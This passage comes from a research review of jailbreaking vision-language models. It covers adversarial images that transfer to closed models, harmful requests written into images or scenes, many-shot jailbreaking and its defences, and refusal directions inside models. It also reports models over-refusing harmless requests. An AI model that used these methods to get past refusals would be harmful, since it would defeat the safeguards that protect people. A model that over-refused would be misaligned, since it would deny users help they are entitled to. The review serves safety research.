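where *Q* is the rotation between them. If *Q* is random and the attacker has chosen the best *δ* for the first model, the effect on the second is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. Its average size, as a fraction of the effect on the first model, is about

√(2/(*πH*)),

where *H* is the length of the vectors. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, this is about 1.2%.

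Although pixels are inputs, altering an image can arguably be treated as changing the model's internal vectors, because the language model directly reads only text. It receives a picture as a sequence of vectors computed by the projection, and each developer's projection encodes images in its own way.

Some of the team's experiments support this. Text jailbreaks found on pairs of Prismatic models transferred to other Prismatic models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Just after the projection, the vectors for the same ordinary pictures looked different in every pair of models the team could compare. When the researchers skipped the vision encoder and the projection and searched directly for harmful vectors to feed into the language model, the vectors they found did transfer. This suggests that the projection is the obstacle, although a user of a commercial product can't insert vectors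 this way.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation. Their experiments also covered only models that connect a separate vision encoder to a language model. Another group had failed to find transfer between versions of Chameleon, a Meta model that handles images and text together from the start. It is less clear that the same explanation applies to Chameleon.

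### Tests on closed models in 2026

The most recent measurements come from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They made altered images using only open models and tested them on commercial ones in August 2026. They reported success rates of 61.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% against Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, each on 1,000 images.

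The researchers altered a photograph of one thing so that a model would take it for a photograph of another, then asked the model for a short description. They counted the attack as a success if GPT-4o judged that the description matched the second photograph. They made no harmful requests, so the study provides no evidence about whether the models would have refused them. But it shows that someone without access to a closed model's weights can make it misdescribe an image, which is a serious problem for a system that acts on the images it receives.

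These results are compatible with Schaeffer's. Vision encoders trained on similar pictures may pick out similar features, much as classifiers do, so if several open encoders represent an image as a dog, a closed one may too. But an image that stops a model from refusing has to change what the language model does with the vectors, and that may depend much more on the individual model. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it on the commercial models.

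*Seeing No Evil* (2026) bears more directly on refusals. It reports a test that paired harmful requests with images made on one open model and sent them to three closed models from 2024. The average attack success rates were 17.0% for GPT-4o, 29.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 10.0%, 5.9% and 11.6% for images made by an older method. The published comparison doesn't include unaltered images, so it isn't clear how many of these requests the models would have fulfilled anyway. The difference between the two methods suggests that the newer images had some effect, at least on Claude and Gemini. The rates also varied a great deal with the choice of requests, and for Gemini they ranged from 11.4% on one public collection to 58.7% on another.

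If other researchers can reproduce these figures, transfer to closed models is possible but unreliable. That would count against the strongest reading of Schaeffer's results, a reading the researchers never endorsed. It would not show that one picture can reliably jailbreak a closed model, as it can an open one. Neither 2026 study measures whether that year's commercial models refuse harmful requests that come with an adversarial image.

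### The record of image classifiers

Image classifiers have had this problem for far longer. Researchers proposed many defences that later turned out to stop only the attacks their inventors had tried. In 2017, for instance, Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial images. In a 2024 conference paper, Qi and colleagues still called defence an open problem after a decade of study.

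The best-established defence is to train the classifier to label adversarial images correctly. Qi's team considered this to require too much computation for models as big as large language models. The defence also usually assumes that the attacker makes only changes too small for people to notice. Someone trying to jailbreak an assistant has no reason to hide the changes, because nobody else needs to see the picture.

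Cleaning up images before the model processes them takes fewer resources. Qi's team found that one such method neutralised the team's altered images, but did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. Jia and colleagues tested six clean-up methods on commercial models. The methods cut the rate of misdescriptions from 85.5% to 68.8% on average, and the most effective still left it at 58.7%.

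Given the record with image classifiers, developers have good reason to doubt any defence tested only on old adversarial images. Adding a few such images to the refusal training is also unlikely to be enough, because an attacker with the model's weights could search for new ones. This record suggests a built-in weakness more than a simple gap in training coverage, though classifiers are a different kind of model.

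Attacks on image classifiers are a poor guide to the risk for closed assistants. Adversarial images transfer readily between classifiers, but images that break refusals mostly have not transferred between vision-language models. Someone attacking a classifier needs only one wrong label, while a jailbreak has to produce a long answer that is correct enough to be useful. A company that runs its own model can also check requests and answers with a separate safety classifier, which an attacker would also have to get past.

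## Experiments with images that carry a request as text or as a scene

Anyone can make a picture of a sentence, without the access to model weights or the search that an adversarial image requires. Vision-language models can read text in pictures and recognise what a photograph shows, because users want help with receipts, road signs and broken appliances. A model that learned to refuse mostly from typed text may therefore understand and answer a harmful request in a picture, even though it would decline the same request if it were typed, which is a very simple case of mismatched generalisation.

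Researchers have tested typographic images, which show words, and scenes, which show a harmful object or activity that the typed question refers to without naming it. Refusals learned from typed text have a fair chance of carrying over to typographic images once the model has read the words. With a scene, the model has to infer what the user is asking for.

### The benchmarks of 2023

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write 500 harmful questions on ten topics that OpenAI and Meta forbid. They put the questions to six open vision-language models, first as typed text and then as typographic images with a harmless typed instruction. They tried each question five times and judged the answers by hand. The average attack success rate was 44.8% for typed questions and 82.5% for images.

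One of the six was a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2's carefully trained chat model. On seven of the topics, including illegal activity and hate speech, typed questions succeeded 5% of the time and images 77%. On the other three, which were requests for expert advice, even typed questions succeeded 67% of the time.

The typographic versions also changed the wording of the questions, which could have explained part of the increase. To check this, the team took 50 questions and typed out the same words that appeared in the full image version. These text prompts succeeded 60%, 30% and 0% of the time on three of the models, compared with 92%, 90% and 82% when the key words were in an image, so the image did matter. But pictures of the original questions, without the new wording, succeeded only 0%, 26% and 4% of the time, which means that even in 2023 moving a question into a picture was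 not enough by itself.

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) also tested scenes. It paired each of 1,680 questions, in 13 categories, with three images: a computer-generated picture of the question's subject, the subject's name in writing, and the two combined. The typed question then referred to the image. The researchers tested 12 models and gave the fullest results for LLaVA-1.5. For its smaller version, the average success rate was 41.0% with typed questions, 45.4% with generated pictures and 71.5% with written phrases.

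These averages hide most of the effect. Five of the 13 categories covered politics and professional advice, where the scoring counted an answer as a failure if, for example, it gave legal advice without a disclaimer. LLaVA failed nearly all of those anyway. Averaging the published figures separately for the two groups gives a clearer picture:

| Categories | Typed question | Generated picture | Written phrase |
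|---|---|---|---|
| Eight plainly harmful ones, such as fraud and malware | 11% | 16% | 55% |
| Five on politics and professional advice | 88% | 92% | 98% |

In the plainly harmful categories, writing the phrase in an image made success almost five times as likely, while a picture of the thing made only a small difference.

Both studies tested models that are now very old. Azulay and colleagues tried the same kinds of image on six models released in 2025 and 2026, using requests from HarmBench and up to five tries per request. The images from *FigStep*, which was published in 2023, succeeded 4% of the time against GPT-5.2 and about 10% against Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B. They still succeeded 46% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49% against Qwen3-VL-235B.

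### When the typed question gives the harm away

In 2024 researchers reported that safety training on text alone protected vision-language models about as well as training that included images, at least on the popular image benchmarks. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the typed questions in many benchmarks, which already describe the harm in the picture. For instance, a picture of gambling comes with a typed question about an online gambling site. A model can refuse based on the question alone, so these benchmarks don't show whether it can recognize harm in an image.

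They defined the leak using a safety judge *J*, which classifies a typed question *T* and an image *I* as safe or unsafe. The question leaks the harm if the pair is unsafe and

*J*(*T*, *I*) = *J*(*T*),

meaning that the judge reaches the same verdict without the image. In four datasets, the judge called between 31% and 91% of the pairs harmful. In every dataset, the share that it called harmful from the typed question alone was less than one percentage point lower.

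This measurement has a weakness, because a judge that makes little use of images would produce the same result even if the typed text leaked nothing about them. The leakage criticism also doesn't apply to the original *FigStep* experiment, where the typed text was harmless. It applies to later uses of the *FigStep* questions in which the typed prompt repeats the image's content.

The training experiments are better evidence. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on text-only safety examples, after which it responded safely to more than 90% of the items in the leaky benchmarks. It responded safely to only 14% of the items in VLSBench, their own set of 2,241 image-question pairs with harmless typed questions. Versions trained on images and text together responded safely to between 21% and 35%.

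Text-only training did make a more capable model, Qwen2-VL-7B, safer on images. It raised the model's share of safe responses on VLSBench from 14% to 67%, while training with images raised it to 78%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without training images. However, VLSBench contains only harmful pairs, so a model that had become cautious about everything would also have scored well.

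Leaks make some earlier results hard to interpret. In Balaji's study, for example, attacks using harmful pictures almost never succeeded after text-only unlearning. Refusals may have carried over to pictures, or the typed questions may have given the models enough information to refuse. Attacks using writing inside images succeeded much more often, which would fit either explanation.

Commercial models also did badly on VLSBench. GPT-4o responded safely in 21% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50%, counting warnings as well as refusals as safe. In some of these cases the user has no harmful aim, so the figures don't show that the models would have fulfilled most harmful requests. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example from a similar benchmark, in which a person who is freezing asks for the warmest spot to put their hands and the picture shows a fire. The question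 and the picture are each innocent, and the model has to notice the danger in combining them. A model that misses it has poor judgement about hazards, which is a different problem from refusals that fail on a new kind of input.

### Written requests and scenes in newer open models

A 2026 experiment avoided leaks by using the same neutral typed question with every picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, took 472 harmful aims and presented each of them in several ways to ten open models. These are the refusal rates for some of the models and the average for all ten:

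| Model | Typed request | Request written in an image | Harmful scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
| Average of all ten | 92.6% | 87.5% | 65.3% |

In 2023, requests written in images had been a far more effective attack than scenes. By 2026, these models refused written requests in images almost as often as typed ones, and scenes had become the more effective attack. Li and colleagues think that the model reads the text in the image and that this triggers the refusals it learned from typed text. Scenes contain no words to trigger those refusals.

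Their conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text and not on the image is a little too strong. Four of the models refused about 90% of the scenes, even though the typed question was identical for every scene and named nothing harmful, so these models must have been responding to the picture.

The study also tested harmful requests that were typed out in full and accompanied by a picture. Liu and colleagues had reported in 2023 that a relevant picture made LLaVA-1.5 much more likely to answer. Five of the ten newer models refused more than 90% of the requests whatever the picture showed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still showed the earlier effect, refusing 91% of typed requests without a picture and 77% with a harmful picture.

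### The same aim in text and in images

To find out whether images are the weaker point, researchers have to convey the same aim in both forms and compare the results. Azulay and colleagues did this for their six models with several pairs of attacks. In one pair the model had to decode the request, and in another it had to infer parts of the request from clues. These are the attack success rates over several attempts:

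| Model | Decoding, text | Decoding, images | Inference, text | Inference, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | not reported | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 38.4% |

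Claude Haiku 4.5 has by far the largest gap between text and images on the decoding task. The gap appears even with a single attempt, where the rates were 4.4% with text and 15.1% with images. The difference for GPT-5.2 is much less certain. The percentages fit a set of 159 requests, so 8.2% and 5.7% would be 13 and 9 successes, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of the other models performed about the same in both forms.

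The order reversed on the inference task, where text was more effective for all five models that the team tested in both forms, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

Two further pairs had mixed results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than twice as vulnerable to images as to text in both, while GPT-5.2 was slightly more vulnerable to text. Across all four pairs, images had the higher success rate in 11 of 23 comparisons.

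Some models are much easier to jailbreak through images than through text on some tasks, even when the request is the same. But this doesn't hold across all models and tasks, so the figures support a narrower claim than the systematic gap between text and images that Azulay and colleagues describe. A developer would have to test each model on several kinds of image, because a good result on one kind is weak evidence about the others.

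### Misreading a picture can look like safety

Misunderstanding may explain the reversal on the inference task. Azulay and colleagues found that models misunderstood the picture versions more often than the text versions, because the pictures were more ambiguous. A model that can't work out what it is supposed to do won't give a harmful answer, so misunderstanding lowers the attack success rate just as a refusal would.

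Suppose a model understands a share *u* of the requests and fulfils a share *c* of those it understands. If it never fulfils a request by accident, then

attack success rate = *u* × *c*.

If a model understands every typed request and fulfils 20% of them, the success rate is 20%. If it understands only 40% of requests sent as pictures but fulfils 45% of those it understands, the success rate is 18%. Pictures then look slightly safer than text, although the model is more than twice as likely to comply with a picture request it has understood. If the developer improves the model's vision so that it understands 90% of the pictures, and changes nothing else, the success rate for pictures rises to about 41%.

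In the earliest studies, some models had low attack success rates because they failed to understand the requests rather than because they refused them. CogVLM, one of the models that Gong's team tested, fulfilled only 8% of the typed questions. It seldom refused them, but it mostly failed to understand questions that came without a picture and would complain that the image didn't mention the subject. When the questions came as typographic images, which it could handle, the success rate was 87%. Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in several models and began to report a refusal rate alongside the attack success rate. One model, IDEFICS, looked safe largely because its answers were irrelevant.

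*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) measured this for requests that involve several images. A judge model sorted the safe answers by the reason they were safe. For LLaVA-1.5, 46.5% were misunderstandings and only 1.8% were refusals that correctly identified the harm. Most of the rest were evasive answers that kept to harmless generalities. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a newer and more capable model, about 6% were misunderstandings, but still only 10% were refusals that identified the harm. These are shares of the safe answers, so they don't show how many unsafe answers each model gave.

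Even in the summary of their study on the conference's website, Azulay and colleagues treat every unfulfilled request as a refusal. They write that the model with the 41% success rate refused the matching text version 89% of the time, but that figure includes any requests the model misunderstood.

Misreading an image can also make a model look more dangerous. Li's judge sorted every response into refusal or compliance. If a model mistook a harmful scene for a harmless one and willingly gave useless instructions, the judge would have counted that as compliance. Some of the gap between scenes and written requests may therefore come from misread images. The same mistake makes a model look safer in studies that report success rates and more dangerous in studies that report refusal rates.

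Azulay and colleagues warn that their attacks may become more effective as models get better at understanding images. This argument is sound if refusals stay as they are, but better vision can also help a model recognise what it should refuse. In Li's experiment, the smallest Qwen3-VL model refused 72% of requests written as text in images and 56% of those shown as scenes, while the largest refused 98% and 89%. These results show that the risk needn't grow with ability, but they don't prove that better vision made the larger models safer, because their safety training may also differ.

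*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test for models that take sound and video as well as text, recommends judging a model's safety only on the requests it has understood. For pictures, researchers could check understanding by putting harmless requests in the same format, much as Fu's team did with harmless aims spread through long texts.

### The effect of attaching any picture at all

A typed request and a request in a picture differ in one more way that has nothing to do with the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, typed out ordinary requests in full and attached a blank white image to them. Some models became much more likely to refuse. These are the refusal rates for 100 harmless borderline requests:

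| Model | No image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

Adding a blank image reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. It hardly affected neutral requests in three of the four models, so it didn't make those models refuse everything. The researchers also found that the blank image's colour and size mattered. A model might reasonably be more careful with images if people attach them more often to harmful requests, but that wouldn't explain why colour and size make a difference.

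The longer input did not cause the effect either. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the largest blank image raised the refusal rate for borderline requests from 54% to 86%, while harmless filler text with the same number of tokens left it at 54%. Three other open models showed no effect from the image.

This complicates comparisons like Azulay's, in which the text versions came without an image. If attaching a picture makes a model more cautious, that caution lowers the success rates of the picture versions, and putting the request in the image may weaken refusals more than those rates suggest. Zhang's team didn't test Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.2, so we don't know how much this affected the figures above. A fairer comparison would attach a blank image to the typed request.

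### Benchmarks that check for leaks and misreadings

A basic check on whether a benchmark really tests images is to remove them. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), which covers dangers in daily life, kept the information in each picture out of the typed question. The models did worse without the pictures, especially on the unsafe cases, as expected if the danger is in the picture. On a sample of 200 VLSBench questions, however, removing the images raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe responses from 16% to 29.5%. The model may have declined to answer because the picture was missing, and the judge may have counted these refusals as safe.

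Several newer benchmarks try to separate the possible causes. *MMJailBench* (2026) varies the harmful aim, the way the request is presented, the content of the picture, and whether the instruction is typed or in the image. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) has 400 scenes with questions that rely on them. Its judge checks each answer against an original typed question that the model never receives, so an answer that is merely unpleasant doesn't count as a successful attack. However, a model that misunderstands the scene will still appear safe.

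*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both leaks and misreadings. It tests 17 models and records separately how well the text and the image hide the harm, so readers can compare questions that give the harm away with questions that don't. It also scores the reliability of a response separately from the risk it poses.

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) changes the evidence in a scenario to test whether the model's response changes with it. The benchmark has 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 altered versions, some of which make an unsafe scenario safe by changing the text or picture. A model that refused because of an alarming word will keep refusing if the word is still there, and a model that never noticed the hazard will answer as it did before. Only a model that understood why the first version was dangerous should switch from caution to help. The eleven models tested made this switch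 in 30% to 58% of cases.

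## Measurements of what happens inside the models

Refusal rates can show that refusals fail on long prompts or images, but not which part of the model's processing is responsible. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect the harm, turn that detection into a tendency to refuse, and maintain the tendency until it produces the first word of its answer. Long prompts and images might disrupt the same step or different ones. Researchers can examine the numbers an open model computes during these steps.

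### Activations, layers and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in a few dozen layers, one after another. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. The layer adds to this vector information from other tokens, which it collects through a mechanism called attention, and the result of a further calculation on the token alone. In nearly all language models, attention reaches only backwards, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it.

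Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

*r* = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests.

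They calculated this vector at every layer, for each of the tokens that chat software inserts after the user's text to mark where the reply begins. They then took the vector that best controlled refusal on other requests as the model's refusal direction.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the team removed the part of every activation that lay along *r*, refusals fell sharply. When it added *r* instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Removing *r* barely changed the models' scores on most tests of general ability, so refusals had not fallen simply because the models were broken.

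Arditi and colleagues offered this as proof that such a direction exists, but they did not establish what it represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" just as well as refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three small open models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the inserted markers, grouped by whether the model would refuse. The team also asked the models whether a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction left it at no. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without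 refusing it. Some jailbreaks had this effect because they weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place.

Refusal also can't be fully described by a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although pushing activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues had already found families of directions that can control refusal. Measuring one direction is still useful, but a low value doesn't prove that every refusal signal is gone.

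### What the measurements can establish

The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests is a vector that shows only a correlation with harmfulness. If the two sets of requests also differ in topic or wording, the vector will reflect those differences too.

A projection measures how far a particular activation lies along a chosen direction. If *m* is the mean activation for harmless requests, one common version is

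score = (*h* − *m*) · *r* / (*r* · *r*),

which gives 0 for the average harmless request and 1 for the average harmful one. Take an invented model whose activations have only two numbers. Harmless requests average (1, 1) and harmful ones (5, 1), so *r* is (4, 0). A new request with the activation (4, 3) scores 12/16, or 0.75. Its second number is well away from both averages, but this has no effect on the score. A projection can show that a signal has weakened, but not what weakened it or whether the model's answer depends on it.

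To find out whether a model's answer depends on an activation, researchers have to change the activation and see what the model writes. Even if the change restores refusal, it doesn't show why refusal failed, because the change may work without reversing the original cause.

The choice of which outcome to measure also matters. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that transferred activations between a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, to find where a small Qwen model's refusal is determined. The researchers measured the probability of the standard opening of a refusal. At some positions this measure suggested a refusal because the model began with "I'm", but it then wrote "I'm happy" instead of "I'm sorry".

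### How a request drifts as demonstrations accumulate

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, put the same harmful request in prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations of compliance. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ran ordinary harmful and harmless prompts to find the two axes along which the activations varied most, then plotted the activations at the last token of the many-shot prompts on the same axes.

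With one demonstration, the points lay among the harmful prompts. Each increase in the number of demonstrations moved them towards the harmless prompts, and with 16 they formed a separate group on the harmless side, although the request stayed the same.

The drift is a correlation, and the team reports no comparison with equally long prompts of harmless exchanges, so some of it may come from the length or the dialogue format. Sixteen demonstrations are also far fewer than the hundreds in Anthropic's experiments. The team read the activations at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that they mainly encode refusal. The activations at the end of the request may still have encoded its harmfulness, while the models only became less likely to refuse. The plot is consistent with both this explanation and the team's interpretation that the models come to represent the request itself as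 harmless.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that in Qwen3-14B, the projection onto the refusal direction shrank for harmful requests as the reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, but hardly changed for harmless ones.

It is less clear how many models drift in this way. Chen and colleagues report that basic many-shot jailbreaking of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 63.5% and 74.8% of the time on two sets of requests. In Kim's experiments, the success rate on the same model stayed below 5% with hundreds of harmful exchanges after an ordinary instruction. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 demonstrations. Harmful demonstrations made Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Gemma 4 31B more compliant but hardly changed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They looked only at answers, so it isn't known whether GPT-OSS-20B's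 activations drift without affecting its refusals or don't drift at all.

### Treating the prompt as a form of fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the prompt to fine-tuning on harmful answers. Reading demonstrations doesn't change a model's weights, but earlier mathematical work had rewritten the effect of a prompt as if it had slightly changed some of them. If these apparent changes match the ones that fine-tuning on the same demonstrations would make, the activation of the final request *x* should shift by about

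Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ −(*η*/*N*) Σ ∇*Z*(*x*) · ∇*L*ᵢ.

Here *N* is the number of demonstrations and *L*ᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer in the *i*th one. The gradients ∇*L*ᵢ and ∇*Z*(*x*) describe how *L*ᵢ and the request's activation *Z*(*x*) would change with each weight, and *η* sets the step size. Each demonstration pushes the activation in the same direction as training on that demonstration would.

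The paper claims that this proves the equivalence, but the derivation begins by defining the activation after the demonstrations as the activation after a training step. It therefore assumes that reading the demonstrations is like fine-tuning and works out what would follow.

The formula is also a first-order approximation, which keeps only effects proportional to the size of the change. This is accurate for small changes, but the drift it is supposed to explain is large enough to carry the request from the harmful region to the harmless one. The authors acknowledge that the approximation leaves out details of the models' design and safety training.

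A more basic problem is that the formula divides by *N*, which turns the sum into an average. If each demonstration contributes about equally, 16 of them move the activation no further than one does. So unless *η* grows with the number of demonstrations, the formula does not explain why adding more has a greater effect, and the derivation gives no reason for *η* to grow.

The comparison with training also fits poorly with one of Dai and Patel's results. Arditi and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. But when Dai and Patel put harmless exchanges in the prompt before harmful ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B complied less often with the final harmful request. The effect of harmless exchanges also depends on the model's earlier training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, these exchanges increased harmful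 compliance after supervised fine-tuning but not after direct preference optimisation.

Researchers could test the idea by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the demonstrations and checking whether its activations shift the same way as when the original reads them. Chen's team reports no such comparison. The Bayesian account, in which demonstrations are evidence that the assistant complies, also predicts a steady drift, so the plot doesn't favour either explanation.

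### One refusal at the end of the prompt

The comparison with fine-tuning suggested a defence to Chen's team. If demonstrations of compliance push the activation one way, a demonstration of refusal might push it back. The team added one short exchange, in which an assistant declines a harmful request, after the user's final request. These are the success rates of many-shot jailbreaking on requests from HarmBench:

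| Model | No defence | One refusal added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper labels these as results with 32 demonstrations. Elsewhere it reports a success rate against Qwen2.5 7B of 22.0% with 32 demonstrations and 39.5% with 256, so the undefended figures are probably each model's highest rate rather than its rate at 32. With the refusal added, the success rate against the two small models stayed at about 4% or less with up to 256 demonstrations. The defence also reduced the success rates of two other attacks, which build up over several turns of conversation, to 0% on all four models, in one case from 100%. Because these results are so uniform, another group needs to confirm them.

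The measured side effects were small. No model lost more than 0.7 points on any of seven tests of general ability and work with long documents, and the extra exchange added about 0.05 seconds to a response from Llama. On two sets of harmless requests, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on the first set and doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on the second. None of these tests measured whether a model with the added refusal still learns as well from hundreds of useful examples. The authors also say future work should include attackers who adapt to the defence.

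The position of the exchange made a large difference. On Llama, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations, and 4.2% with it at the end. Chen and colleagues explain the last result as a corrective push that brings the activation of the harmful request back to where it would have been. This can't happen in a model that reads from left to right, because the request's activations depend only on the text up to that point. An exchange that comes after the request can affect only its own tokens and later ones, including the token from which the model starts its answer.

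A refusal placed at the start or in the middle, by contrast, comes before the request and could change the request's activations. The refusal helped least in those positions, so the placement test counts against the explanation it was meant to support. A simpler explanation is that the model gives most weight to what it read last. Dai and Patel found a strong effect of this kind when they changed the order of demonstrations. In Anthropic's study, too, refusals placed before the user's prompt helped very little.

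The experiment shows that adding a little text at the end of the prompt can restore refusals after many demonstrations. But the team changed the prompt and reported only the answers, so the result doesn't establish that the drift had caused the refusals to fail. A better causal test would keep the prompt unchanged, restore the lost part of the activation, and check whether the model refuses.

### A refusal signal that fades between layers

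Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made this kind of intervention for images in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o-2.6, two small open models that accept text, images, sound and video. They presented each of 520 harmful requests in 11 ways. Some versions put the whole request into one kind of input, such as speech or writing in an image. Others split the request, with a typed question referring to an image that contained the key word.

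Qwen2.5-Omni refused more than 90% of requests for each kind of input alone, but only about 75% of requests that combined two or more kinds. MiniCPM-o refused about 50% of the combined requests. The single-input results match those of Li's team, whose models refused requests written in images almost as often as typed ones.

The researchers then measured the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-Omni at each layer, on a scale where the average harmless typed request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. Requests that used a single kind of input stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Requests that combined kinds of input climbed to about 0.95 at layer 12, dropped abruptly, and recovered only to about 0.7. This suggests the model detected something harmful early on and then partly lost the signal.

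The signal might have become weaker or might have turned in a different direction. To find out, the team calculated a separate refusal vector for each way of presenting the requests and compared it with the vector for typed text. The strength of the signal along the text direction is

relative strength = length ratio × cosine of the angle between the vectors.

The signal for combined inputs pointed in roughly the same direction as the signal for text but was much weaker. The vectors for combined inputs were 0.45 to 0.72 times as long as the text vector, and their cosines with it were 0.73 to 0.86. A vector with a length ratio of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.8 would have a relative strength of 0.48, the product of the two. Across all the presentations, differences in length accounted for 88.3% of the variation and differences in direction for 9.8%.

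These figures also suggest that the recovery to 0.7 was smaller than it looks. By these figures, the gap between harmful and harmless combined requests is roughly 0.3 to 0.6 on the same scale. If that is right, part of the 0.7 was unrelated to harm, and harmless combined requests would also have scored above 0.

Wang and colleagues split only the requests that combined kinds of input, so the weakness they attribute to the interaction between those kinds may come partly from the splitting. Fu's team found that splitting a harmful aim lowers safety even when everything is text. Testing the same requests with both parts typed would show how much of the effect comes from the image.

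In the intervention, the team added a refusal vector shared by all kinds of input to Qwen2.5-Omni's activations at layers 15 to 17. These are the averages for text combined with images, sound or video:

| Strength of the addition | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 95.2% |
| 0.02 | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 82.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 46.2% |

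At the lowest strength, the model refused many more harmful requests and still answered nearly as many harmless ones. At the highest strength, it refused more than half of the harmless requests, so a strong enough vector causes refusal regardless of content. The vector from typed text alone worked almost as well at the lowest strength: the model refused 91.9% of harmful requests and answered 93.7% of harmless ones. This is good evidence that the model can use a refusal signal from text when part of the request is in another form.

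The team then trained small additional networks that choose the strength for each input. These raised the average refusal rate of three models from 69.9% to 91.2%. On requests that combined text, images and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal rate rose from 52% to almost 100%, but MiniCPM-o's rose only from 25% to 41%. The team had examined the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni alone, and its findings may not hold for MiniCPM-o.

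### Carrying the refusal signal from text to pictures

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that are harmful only when read together with the picture. In a pilot test, responses were safe 98.3% of the time when the text stated the harm and 53.3% when only the picture showed it.

The researchers read 200 unsafe answers from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model answered the typed question as if the risky part of the picture weren't there. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky content without raising any concern. When asked for tips on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", for instance, it correctly identified the item as a firearm and then gave general advice.

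To test the effect of the text, the team paired the same unsafe picture with two versions of a question, one openly harmful and the other innocently worded. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two versions produced similar activations along an axis for general meaning but very different ones along the refusal axis. Harmful wording evidently strengthened the refusal signal much more than the picture alone did.

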